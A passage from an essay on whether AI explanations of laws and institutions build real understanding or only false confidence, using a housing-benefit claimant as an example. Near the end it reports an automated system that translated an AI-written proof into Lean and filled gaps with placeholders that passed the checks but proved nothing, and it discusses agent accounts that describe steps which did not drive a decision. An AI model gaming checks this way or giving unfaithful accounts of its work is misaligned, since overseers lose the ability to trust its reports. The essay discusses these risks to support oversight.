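| 30 points to felt understanding only | After about 20 years | 30 |
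| 30 points to both felt and actual understanding | After about 20 years | 60 |

In the last two cases, the public stays quiet for the same length of time, so an observer who only counted complaints could not tell the two societies apart. But when the public acts, one society understands its institutions half as well as the other.

The main reply to this case is that AI differs from earlier interpreters. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) responds to the objection that science has always lost understanding and survived. It argues that AI can take over a task without anyone holding the understanding it displaces. Earlier tools also left people to judge the results, whereas AI can check and criticize them too. The paper is about science, but the same distinction applies to law. When a client relied on a lawyer to interpret a contract, the lawyer understood it, and a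 second lawyer could check the first one's reading. If AI systems write a law, interpret it and review the decisions made under it, there may be no one who understands the law and can check their work.

Housing benefit is far from that situation. Thousands of caseworkers, advisers and judges understand the rules that Amina needs, so someone can correct the chatbot if it misleads her. The reply is much stronger for a system that AI designed from the start.

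### When AI mediation is a remedy and when it is a cover

Whether AI mediation helps or hides the problem depends on what happens around the explanation as much as on the explanation itself.

| | Remedy | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| What people gain | They understand more without the AI, or know what they have not grasped | They only feel more confident |
| What the explanation includes | Exceptions, disputes and uncertainty that affect the reader | A simple rule, with no sign that anything is missing |
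| Who can check it | Independent people who understand the system | Only other AI systems, or people who rely on them |
| What people can do with it | Challenge the decision and get a second look | Accept the decision |
| What happens to the system | Institutions make it simpler | Institutions let it grow because AI can explain it |

People don't need to meet the first condition for every system they use. Amina can manage without understanding housing law if independent advisers understand it and she can appeal. The most dangerous combination is false confidence with no independent check, because neither the public nor the experts would have reason to look more closely.

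The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers of AI agents present an agent's plan, the tools it used and its intermediate steps as a coherent account, so that reviewers don't have to search through logs. It also recommends that organizations using agents choose which important decisions the system must bring to people's attention. A coherent account would help reviewers only if it faithfully explained how the agent reached its decision. If it described steps that did not determine the decision, it could leave reviewers worse off than a confusing log, because the log would at least make them suspicious.

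Park goes further and wants AI systems to state the claims behind important decisions in a form a computer can check, because a fluent explanation can make an invalid argument persuasive. This could work for parts of a benefit calculation, but a computer can't prove that a landlord behaved reasonably. Even in mathematics, people have to inspect what the computer accepted. Park describes a research team that used an automated system to translate an AI-generated proof into the language of the proof checker Lean. Where Lean's library lacked the necessary mathematics, the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing.

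People affected by a decision also need a way to test its explanation. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends short letters that give reasons in plain language, and a predictable way to contest the outcome and get a response. The letter alone might only persuade Amina to give up. If she also has a right to a review, she can point out that the office counted the same wage twice, and a caseworker has to check whether she is right.

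Simplifying the system is the hardest condition to keep, because good explanations reduce the pressure to do it. San Francisco used AI to find requirements it could remove, whereas simplexity makes the law sound simpler without simplifying it. Once AI can guide most citizens through a 900-page benefits law, a legislature has less reason to shorten it.
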